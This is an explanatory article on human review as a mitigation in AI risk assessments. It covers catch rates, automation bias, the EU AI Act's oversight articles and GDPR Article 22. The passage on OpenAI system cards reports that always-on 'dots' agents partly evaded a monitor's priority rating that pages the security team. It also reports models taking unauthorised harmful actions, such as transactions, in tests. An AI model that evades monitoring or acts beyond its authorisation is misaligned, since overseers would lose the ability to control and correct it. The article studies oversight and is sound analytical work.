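# Human review as a mitigation in AI risk assessments

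## What a risk assessment claims when it lists human review

Human review is a safeguard in which a person checks an AI system's output or proposed action and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. For example, a doctor reads the note that an AI tool drafted from a consultation and corrects it before it enters the patient's record. An adviser at a job centre looks at the category an algorithm picked for a job seeker and may choose another. Human review is one part of human oversight, which also includes monitoring a running system, intervening in it and stopping it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk.

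Organisations that build or use AI systems write risk assessments, which set out how a system could do harm and what will limit that harm. These assessments often list human review without much detail. In their interdisciplinary framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard but typically don't specify what it should involve.

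### From hazard to residual risk

An assessment starts from hazards, the ways in which a system could cause harm. For each hazard, the assessor estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be; Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two. The assessor then lists the mitigations, the measures relied on to make the harm less likely or less severe. The risk that remains after accounting for the mitigations is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable.

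For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the same law requires this sequence. The provider, meaning the body that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service, must judge the residual risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and must keep revisiting that judgement for as long as the system is in use. It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then use controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give the deployer, the body that uses the system, information and, where appropriate, training. A review step therefore has to deal with the errors that better design failed to remove. It does not justify skipping the design work, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, warns against using it that way. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated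 Decision-Making* (2025) lists as a flawed assumption the idea that human oversight can make up for an underperforming algorithm.

An ambient AI scribe records a medical consultation and summarises it for the patient's record. One hazard is that the summary gives the wrong dose of a drug. The likelihood of harm depends on how often the tool writes a wrong dose and how often someone then acts on it, and the severity could range from no harm to a fatal overdose. Under "mitigation", the assessor may well write that a clinician reviews every note. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (ACSQHC, 2025) likewise tells clinicians that they must review all outputs of such scribes for accuracy and quality.

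Adding that line to the assessment lowers the residual risk on paper, so it implies that fewer wrong doses will reach patients because somebody reads the notes. Researchers use the same standard to define effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues measure it by the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, ask for oversight that reliably reduces the risks. Signing each note would not be enough to meet either definition.

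### Before, during or after the output takes effect

"A human checks it" can describe three different arrangements, and an assessor needs to know which one is meant because a person can still stop different errors in each.

When each action needs prior approval, the output takes effect only after a person accepts it. Only this arrangement is human review in the strict sense. In principle the reviewer can stop any error that shows in the output, since nothing has happened yet. But some errors show only across many cases. A lending algorithm that turns down one group of applicants too often may produce refusals that each look reasonable. Approval also takes time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the "human in the loop" among the safeguards for general-purpose AI but calls it often impractical, for instance in chat applications with millions of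 users. The review must also happen before the output has any effect. As EDPS points out, a system that picks out people for arrest can do harm before the human assessment that leads to their release.

Supervision of a running system is a looser arrangement. The system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car. The supervisor can stop an error only while it is still unfolding, and after that can only try to prevent the next one. Supervision can still help a good deal when harm builds up slowly, but it helps very little when harm occurs within a second or two. EDPS cites the death of a pedestrian hit by one of Uber's self-driving test cars in Arizona in 2018. Investigators later found that the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone at the time. Some assessments rely on the system to alert the supervisor when it encounters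 a situation it can't handle. EDPS counts this among the flawed assumptions too, because a system may have no mechanism for recognising that it should hand over control, even when its own uncertainty is high.

In the third arrangement, staff check a sample of outputs after the decisions have taken effect. They can reverse wrong decisions where that is still possible, and their findings can lead the developer to retrain or redesign the system, which reduces future errors. This kind of review does much less for people whose cases have already been decided. If staff check a random tenth of decisions, they never see about nine in ten of the wrong ones, however good they are at spotting errors.

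Many organisations will want more than one of these. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on a single patient, while a system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance across many patients. Both are oversight, but only the radiologist can prevent harm to that patient.

### Counting the errors that get through

When a reviewer looks at an output before it takes effect, the result depends on whether the output was right and on what the reviewer did. A wrong output may be stopped or corrected, which is a catch, or it may get through. A correct output may pass untouched, or the reviewer may change it into a wrong one, which is a wrongful override. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect and stop or correct. Error prevalence is the share of the outputs reaching reviewers that are wrong. (This can differ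 from the system's overall error rate, for instance where the system sends only its doubtful cases to a person.)

Langer and colleagues treat this kind of checking as signal detection, the framework psychologists use for tasks such as picking out a faint tone in noise. In this framework, a reviewer can raise the catch rate just by becoming more suspicious, but will then also change more outputs that were fine. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs. Wrongful overrides can cancel some or all of the benefit of review, and the arithmetic below does not include them.

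Suppose that the scribe drafts 1,000 notes and 50 of them contain a harmful error, so that error prevalence is 5%. A clinician reviews every note. The number of wrong notes left is the number of notes times the error prevalence times (1 − catch rate):

| Catch rate | Wrong notes stopped | Wrong notes left | Share of all notes still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 2% |
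| 20% | 10 | 40 | 4% |

The sentence "a human reviews every output" is true in all three rows, and it would be true even if reviewers caught no errors. An assessor who relies on it to record a residual risk near zero has assumed the top row's catch rate without saying so. If the actual catch rate is the one in the bottom row, four fifths of the original errors remain.

The rate at which reviewers agree with the system doesn't determine the catch rate either. EDPS cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If the clinicians in the scribe example agreed with the system at the same rate, they would change 50 of the 1,000 notes. The catch rate would be 100% if those were exactly the 50 wrong notes. It would be zero if all 50 had been correct, and the clinicians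 would probably have made some of them worse.

### Why a competent reviewer may still miss errors

The main reason to doubt that a qualified person would come near the top row is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. It was a concern in aviation well before today's AI systems. Skitka, in *Automation*, the final report on a research programme for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error it can produce. In a commission error, a person follows an automated directive or warning without verifying it, or despite contrary indications. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review of the empirical studies, concludes that automation bias leads to both kinds of error when decision aids are imperfect.

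A tool that looks for bleeding on head scans can lead a radiologist to make errors of commission or omission. Reporting a bleed because the tool marked one, against the evidence of the image, is a commission error. Missing a real bleed because the tool marked nothing is an omission error. The distinction matters to anyone reading a risk assessment. If a hospital sends a radiologist only the scans that the tool has flagged, the assessment can truthfully say that a human reviews every flag, even though nobody reviews the scans where the tool missed a bleed.

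Automation bias also complicates a common argument for adding a reviewer, that several imperfect safeguards can be strong together. Bengio and colleagues describe this approach, defence-in-depth, as layering independent safeguards so that if one fails, others can still prevent the harm. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer while judging the case is not fully independent of the AI. When the AI is wrong in a plausible way, the reviewer is more likely to be wrong too, so an assessor who multiplies the two failure rates as if they were unrelated will underestimate the residual risk.

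### What has to happen for a catch

A wrong output is caught only if a whole chain of conditions holds:

1. The reviewer looks at the output. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.
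2. The reviewer can recognise the error. This takes knowledge, and it takes something to compare the output with. A colleague who signs off the scribe's note without having heard the consultation has no way of telling that the patient named a different dose.
3. The reviewer has enough time to do so. Content moderators, in another of the EDPS's examples, must assess flagged material within seconds.
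4. The reviewer may act on what he or she finds. Poland's employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged overrides or prohibited them.
5. The reviewer corrects the error properly. A clinician who spots a wrong dose and types in another wrong dose has detected the error and left the patient no safer.

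The catch rate is the product of the rates at which these links hold, provided that each rate is measured among the errors that reach that link. If each of the five holds for 90% of the errors that reach it, the catch rate is about 59%, close to the middle row of the table. If four hold at 90% and the other at 30%, it falls to about 20%, the bottom row. These percentages are invented, but the catch rate can never exceed the rate of the weakest link. If managers let only half of the corrections stand, for example, the catch rate can't exceed 50%, however skilled the reviewers are.

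Researchers also divide the chain in other ways. Sterz and colleagues require that the person has causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the right information is available, whether people detect it and interpret it correctly, whether they can act, and whether an intervention is feasible. Both lists largely overlap with the five links, except that the links don't treat intentions separately. EDPS reads Robodebt as a failure of intentions, since the staff had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the notices. It is probably more practical for an assessor to check whether staff opened and read the cases, which can leave a record, than to ask about their motives, which usually don't.

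Each link can be examined separately, with its own kind of evidence. A test on cases with known answers and no time limit shows whether reviewers can recognise the errors. Comparing the minutes a proper check takes with the minutes the workload allows shows whether they have the time. Whether they may act depends partly on written rules and partly on what happens to people who use them. Keeping the links separate is useful because a remedy for one does not fix another. The Polish advisers also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Better training might have helped them spot a wrong category, but in the offices where the manager had forbidden overrides, the category would have stood anyway.

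## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it requires deployers to choose overseers with the competence and authority for the job. But it barely addresses how much time a reviewer needs, and it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation can produce every document the Act requires without knowing how many errors its reviewers stop.

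### Which systems, and from when

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk on two grounds. The first is use in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring or asylum. The second applies to AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law requires a third-party conformity assessment. Many medical devices that contain AI are high-risk on this second ground.

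The oversight duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but days before that date *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 9, 14 or 26, so an assessor can already work from the text that will apply.

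Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies only once its design changes significantly, and this exemption also covers units of the same model sold later. A private clinic could buy a diagnostic tool in 2029 to which Article 14 does not apply, because the maker first sold that model in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. For regulated products, the European Union has also told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people equally well. In those cases, product law may replace parts of Articles 9 to 15.

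Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. The draft is not binding, and the Commission may since have adopted a final text. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, and one of its conditions is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this exception because the provider itself judges whether it applies, and because a system that only "supports" a decision can still influence it. The provider must document its judgement that the exception applies, and authorities can ask to see that documentation.

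### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Much of the later legal argument depends on the word "effectively".

Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters particularly where these risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, which fits the order in Article 9, where design comes before controls. This purpose means that oversight under the Act is judged by the risk it removes. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that the Act does not list human autonomy as an aim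 of oversight, although much of the earlier literature did.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a radiology tool could have a built-in measure that blocks the release of a report until the doctor has opened the scan. The provider could also instruct the hospital, as deployer, to have a second doctor read every report, but this reduces risk only if the hospital has a second doctor free to do it.

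The fourth paragraph lists what the system, as supplied, must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
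- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

Human review depends mainly on point (d), while point (e) suits someone supervising a running system. Points (a) and (c) help a reviewer recognise an error. None of the five points requires that the reviewer have enough time for each case. The list describes what people can do, so a reviewer who could override the system but never does would seem to satisfy (d). Only the requirement in the article's first paragraph that oversight be effective counts against that reading.

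Paragraph 5 sets a much more concrete requirement for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 sets a number of reviewers or requires approval before every action.

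The word "separately" matters because a second check catches fewer false matches if the second verifier follows the first. If each verifier would reject 60% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, a false match would pass both checks 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the second verifier always agreed with the first, a false match would pass 40% of the time. The rate for two people who never speak to each other will probably fall between these figures, since a close lookalike is likely to fool both.

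The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Many of the systems the rule would otherwise cover are probably used in these fields, so an assessor should check the national law before counting on a second reviewer.

### Testing under Article 9

Article 9 also requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. According to the European Commission's text, the tests must ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in that part of the Act, including Article 14. On a natural reading, a provider should therefore test whether people can oversee the system, and an assessor has good grounds to ask for the results. A useful metric would be the share of known errors that typical users found with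 the actual interface. But the Act doesn't name any such metric, and a provider might argue that a review of the design is enough.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider must take into account the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer. It can warn a hospital that a proper check takes ten minutes, but it has no control over whether the hospital doubles each radiologist's caseload.

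### What falls to the deployer

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The summary that introduces the European Commission's *Article 26* shortens this to "competent human oversight". Managers who prohibit overrides, as some did in the Polish job centres, take away the authority that the article requires. The article doesn't mention time, but one can fairly argue that a reviewer with thirty seconds for a ten-minute check lacks "necessary support".

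The deployer may decide how to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. It must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think that even use that follows them may present a risk as the Act defines it. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If those logs record when each case opened and closed, they may be the best available record of how reviewers worked.

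Article 4 sets a separate duty on AI literacy, which has become weaker. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The change does not lower the standard for people assigned to oversee a high-risk system, because Article 26 still requires them to have the necessary competence and training. A general AI course for all staff is weak evidence that a reviewer can spot errors in the specific system they oversee.

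Some deployers must also describe their oversight in writing. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Critical infrastructure is exempt. The assessment must cover the processes in which the deployer will use the system, the people it is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe how the deployer implements human oversight according to the instructions for use, and what happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when something in it changes.

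Article 27 requires only a description of oversight, so a deployer can write one without measuring what its reviewers catch. The 2026 amendment lets deployers refer to, or copy from, a data protection impact assessment they have already done. This saves work, but deployers could also copy an old, untested claim about human review.

### What the Act leaves open

An assessor checking a claim of compliance can ask for evidence on everything in the middle column of the table below. The right-hand column lists what the assessor must decide without guidance from the Act.

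| Subject | What the Act requires | What it does not set |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An interface through which people can oversee the system effectively | Which features are enough |
| Instructions | Oversight measures for the deployer, where the provider relies on them | Minutes per case, or cases per reviewer |
| Reviewers | Competence, training, authority and support | A qualification, a number of training hours or a pass mark |
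| Automation bias | A system supplied so that overseers can remain aware of it | How often reviewers may follow a wrong output |
| Power to act | The ability to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system | An expected override rate |
| Result | Residual risk that the provider judges acceptable | A minimum catch rate, or a limit on wrongful overrides |

There is a reasonable case for leaving these numbers out, because the same law covers exam marking, asylum claims and medical devices, and a catch rate that is adequate for one would be dangerously low for another. Standards could supply some of the numbers. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to meet the requirement the standard covers.

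The standards have been slow to arrive. Laux and Ruschemeier noted in 2025 that there was still no standard that might suggest how to raise awareness of automation bias, and in July 2026 the European Union was still citing late standards as a reason to postpone the rules. Corrêa and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the International Organization for Standardization was working on guidelines for human oversight, numbered 42105. But an international guideline does not by itself bring the presumption of conformity, and neither does the guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Until the Official Journal lists a standard that covers Article 14, providers will mostly have to argue from the text that their oversight is effective. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and 26, which could leave them less to argue.

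### Can anyone enforce awareness of a bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that authorities can easily enforce it.

Part of the problem is that Article 14 places the duty to address automation bias on the provider alone. Research links automation bias to the interface and the information on it, but also to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer controls most of the rest, but Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers must address the causes they control. That reading is plausible, but the text doesn't state it explicitly.

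Compliance with the awareness duty is hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet the duty just by adding a line to the manual saying that people tend to over-rely on AI, since Article 14 requires effective oversight and a warning that changes nothing is not effective. They suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could itself count as evidence that the provider or deployer had failed. But careful reviewers also make mistakes, so showing bias usually takes many decisions, preferably in an experiment, and re-running a workplace as an experiment after the event would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could look at what reviewers were told about the bias or check time stamps for signs of inattention.

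Even an expert needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example from Langer and colleagues. A provider says its tool is fair as long as each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool then invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test, but the gap is only one person, and a recruiter could look at the candidates and conclude that the shortlist was fair. If the recruiter accepts it, an outsider can't easily tell whether the recruiter deferred to the tool or exercised sound judgement.

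This difficulty is real when reviewers judge fairness but much smaller when they check facts. A drug dose in a consultation note, for example, can be checked against what the doctor said. The argument is also mostly about proving bias afterwards, in a dispute over particular decisions. A deployer can avoid much of the difficulty by testing its reviewers beforehand on cases with known answers. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing a possible gold standard, though they expect little willingness to make it compulsory. They propose, more modestly, that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

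They also point out that Article 14 addresses the risk of trusting the system too much but not the risk of trusting it too little. A provider trying to comply might design an interface that nudges people to reject outputs, and the resulting wrongful overrides would harm the deployer and the people whose cases are being decided.

### The case against relying on oversight rules

A more basic objection is that laws like this one ask for something people can't do. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on American risk-scoring tools. By "human oversight" Green means a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm gives its prediction, which is close to human review. Green sorted the documents by their central demand:

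- Twenty restrict decisions made *solely* by automated means. Green objects that almost any human involvement gets round such a rule, and that most of the controversial government systems already had a person making the final decision.
- Fourteen stress human discretion, typically by saying that staff may override the algorithm. Green's reply is that people are bad at judging when to do so, and often override in ways that make the decision worse.
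- Seven want human input to be "meaningful". None of these defines the term. They imply that reviewers should be able to disagree, should understand the algorithm and should weigh all the relevant information, and Green finds that each of these either fails to improve decisions or is very hard to achieve.

Green first concludes that the policies lack evidence, since most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight required. There are exceptions. In one evaluation Green cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. One reason oversight is difficult is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to identify its bad predictions, which can be harder than making a prediction themselves.

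Green's second conclusion is that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing on condition that they exercised discretion. Green argues that a court with those doubts should have examined the tool more closely. A human reviewer also gives the organisation someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief, who had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the investigation rather than the technology.

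The EDPS raises similar practical concerns. Its list of mistaken assumptions includes the beliefs that automation leaves human judgement unchanged and that a decision is not automated as long as a person supervises it. To counter the second, the EDPS describes the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. The list also includes the belief that people and machines together always do better than either alone. The Boeing 737 MAX is a counterexample. Its software automatically adjusted the stabiliser, and pilots were supposed to handle whatever the software could not. They had too little training and information to override it reliably in an emergency, and two aircraft crashed.

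Green would keep oversight but make it *institutional*, so that an agency must justify a system before adopting it. The agency must first show that the use is acceptable, since some uses should stay off limits however accurate the algorithm is. It then considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only if tests show that it helps them.

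The agency needs evidence that people can oversee the system if they are expected to do so. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and inexpensive, then testing the professionals who would use the tool, and monitoring the system once it is in service. The agency then submits its full justification to the public or an elected body for approval. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

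### How far the Act answers these objections

Green was writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, and defenders of the adopted law can fairly reply that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a review step that catches nothing does not comply merely because it exists. The main duties fall on the provider, who must design the system for oversight, and on the deployer, who must choose and support the staff under Article 26. That makes it harder to put all the blame on the caseworker who accepted the system's output. The Act also combines oversight with separate requirements for data, accuracy and robustness, and it prohibits some uses outright, though Green thought the proposal's list of prohibitions minimal.

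The Act's requirements address the criticism that human oversight creates false security better than the criticism that people can't do the job, because requiring effective oversight doesn't make it possible. If reviewers cannot recognise a system's errors, the Act implies that the provider must redesign the system or find another control, but some providers will be tempted to conclude that the reviewers need more training. The Act also omits the most demanding parts of Green's proposal. It does not expressly require deployers to test the system with their own staff before use. Under Article 27, the deployer must notify the authority of its assessment, but nobody has to approve it.

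Corrêa and colleagues also find that the Act only partly achieves its aims. They criticise how it divides oversight duties between provider and deployer, and its lack of provisions on organisational oversight and the duration of oversight. They also warn that explanations meant to help reviewers may make them rely on the AI more. Organisations can voluntarily do better than the Act requires. For example, a risk assessor can adopt Green's central rule, that oversight should count as ineffective until there is evidence that it works, without waiting for legislation.

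### Why token review is already legally weak

The AI Act's duties do not apply until December 2027, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already does. Its Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Green warns that this rule may encourage deployers to try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities said in joint guidance that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture", and the UK Information Commissioner's Office said that a human rubber stamp does not take a decision outside Article 22.

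The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA produced the score, and a separate lender decided on the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision counts as automated under the GDPR if the automated result was decisive, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could meet Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act in full and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

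A deployer that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 therefore needs some evidence that its reviewers' judgement affects the outcome. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is in effect automated. Reviewers could lower their agreement rate by rejecting some outputs at random, but this would not help the people whose cases they decide.

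## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

An assessor can only look for evidence that human review works if the claim is precise enough to turn out false. "A human approves every important action" is hard to test because it leaves out which errors the person should stop and how many. OpenAI publishes detailed figures on this kind of safeguard, but they mostly measure how often the AI asks for approval rather than how often the person notices an error.

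### What OpenAI measures when users approve actions

Developers report a model's safety tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers an agent that browses the web, runs code and can work with a user's files and email. It lists the risk that the agent makes a mistake, such as buying the wrong product, and names two mitigations. The agent asks the user to confirm before it completes an action with outside effects, such as a purchase or an email. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent also runs in "watch mode", which pauses it if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. Both mitigations depend on the user noticing the mistake.

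In OpenAI's testing, the agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that called for it, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of limitations in the test. For critical actions, such as financial transactions, the figure was at least 99.9%. These results are useful because a user can't stop a purchase that the agent never mentions. But the results for this risk don't include how often users notice that something is wrong when the agent asks.

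Suppose users catch 30% of the mistakes the agent shows them. They would stop about 27% of all mistakes if the agent asked 91% of the time, and 30% if it always asked. The real figure could be below 27%, because OpenAI measured how often the agent asks across all relevant actions, and the agent may ask less often when it is making a mistake. For example, it might save a confidential file in a public folder without asking because it thinks the folder is private.

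OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives similar scores for a newer family of models. The largest model, Sol, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general, close to GPT-5.2's general score of 0.94. Again, the section on confirmations has no figure for users. Companies that build products on these models can also customise the confirmation policy, which sets out when the model must ask. A company that loosens the policy can't rely on scores that OpenAI obtained with a stricter one.

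The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come closer to measuring harm. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made accidents more likely. It counted how often a model took harmful actions the user had not authorised, both with and without the confirmation policy.

| Model and outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
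|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all harmful outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all harmful outcomes | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy removed more than half of Sol's harmful outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's, so an assessor shouldn't assume that the benefit measured for one model will hold for another. The comparison measures the model's behaviour under the policy, and OpenAI doesn't report alongside it how well users judged the requests.

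OpenAI also relies on its own staff. When Astra models use tools inside the company, a monitoring system looks for misaligned behaviour and pages people who can stop the work. Those people can only act on the cases that reach them. OpenAI tested whether its "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, could evade the monitoring, and they had some success in avoiding the priority rating that pages the security team.

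OpenAI has measured something close to a catch rate for an automated reviewer called Auto-review, a second AI model that approves or blocks certain commands from an agent. To test it on dots, OpenAI took records of its employees' agents at work and edited them so that an action was no longer allowed. It made 30 such cases for each of six kinds of problem and counted how many Auto-review rejected. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often Auto-review blocked ordinary work. A developer could show similar cases to human users and count how many they reject.

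In fairness, OpenAI doesn't present confirmations as sufficient. On its help page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI warns that the safeguards "don't eliminate all risks".

### What puts a person in a position to catch errors

Before anyone has measured a catch rate, an assessor can at least check whether the reviewer is able to do the job. Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer as one who meets four conditions.

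The overseer must have causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or what results from it. How much power is enough depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or making decisions that the workplace ignores by default. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as real.

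Epistemic access means that the overseer understands what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. The overseer doesn't need perfect knowledge.

Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep or a dull job can take it away. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight becomes ineffective, however well qualified that person is.

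Finally, overseers need fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. People can fail this condition without malice. For example, a hiring manager may have to correct unfair scores from an AI tool and also invite only the best candidates. If correcting them means inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave the scores alone.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Conversely, if an organisation asks someone to approve cases without letting them see the relevant documents, it has little ground to blame them for the errors they miss.

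The four conditions don't measure how effective an overseer is. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They call an overseer effective when he or she is effective *enough* for the context, but leave open how much is enough. That is reasonable because their definition has to cover both factory robots and university admissions. But two assessors could agree that a reviewer meets all four conditions and still disagree about whether that reviewer stops half of the errors or nearly all of them.

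### A template for describing oversight

The 2026 framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* adds a practical template for describing such arrangements. Gaube and colleagues separate the task that the AI performs or assists from the oversight of that task, and they divide oversight into at least three layers: real-time (single outputs), systemic (performance over many cases) and compliance (regulations and contracts). For each relevant layer, the person filling in the template records the purpose of the oversight, the people and technology involved, and the organisation around them. They then describe how the overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene.

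Keeping the layers apart makes it harder to count the same safeguard twice, or to present a monthly fairness report as if it could stop a wrong decision as it is being made. The template also has a line for risks in the oversight itself, such as uncertainty about who should escalate a problem. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other.

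That hiring case is the researchers' own illustration, but it resembles what a deployer would have to write. An AI system scores video interviews from 0 to 100 for how well the applicant fits the job. Poor audio makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A tool warns the hiring manager of transcription errors and poor audio, and the manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. The description covers which errors matter, who should catch them, what that person sees besides the score, and what they can do.

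The hiring example is vague about time and results. It includes the risk that bad scores may go unnoticed because there are many applicants and little time, but doesn't estimate the minutes per applicant or the share of bad scores that the manager will catch. The template has a line for measurable outcomes of oversight, such as reduced error rates, but the example leaves it out. A deployer could use the template for the description of oversight that Article 27 of the AI Act will require, but would have to add these numbers itself.

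### The fields of a checkable claim

Another person can check a claim about human review if it contains seven entries:

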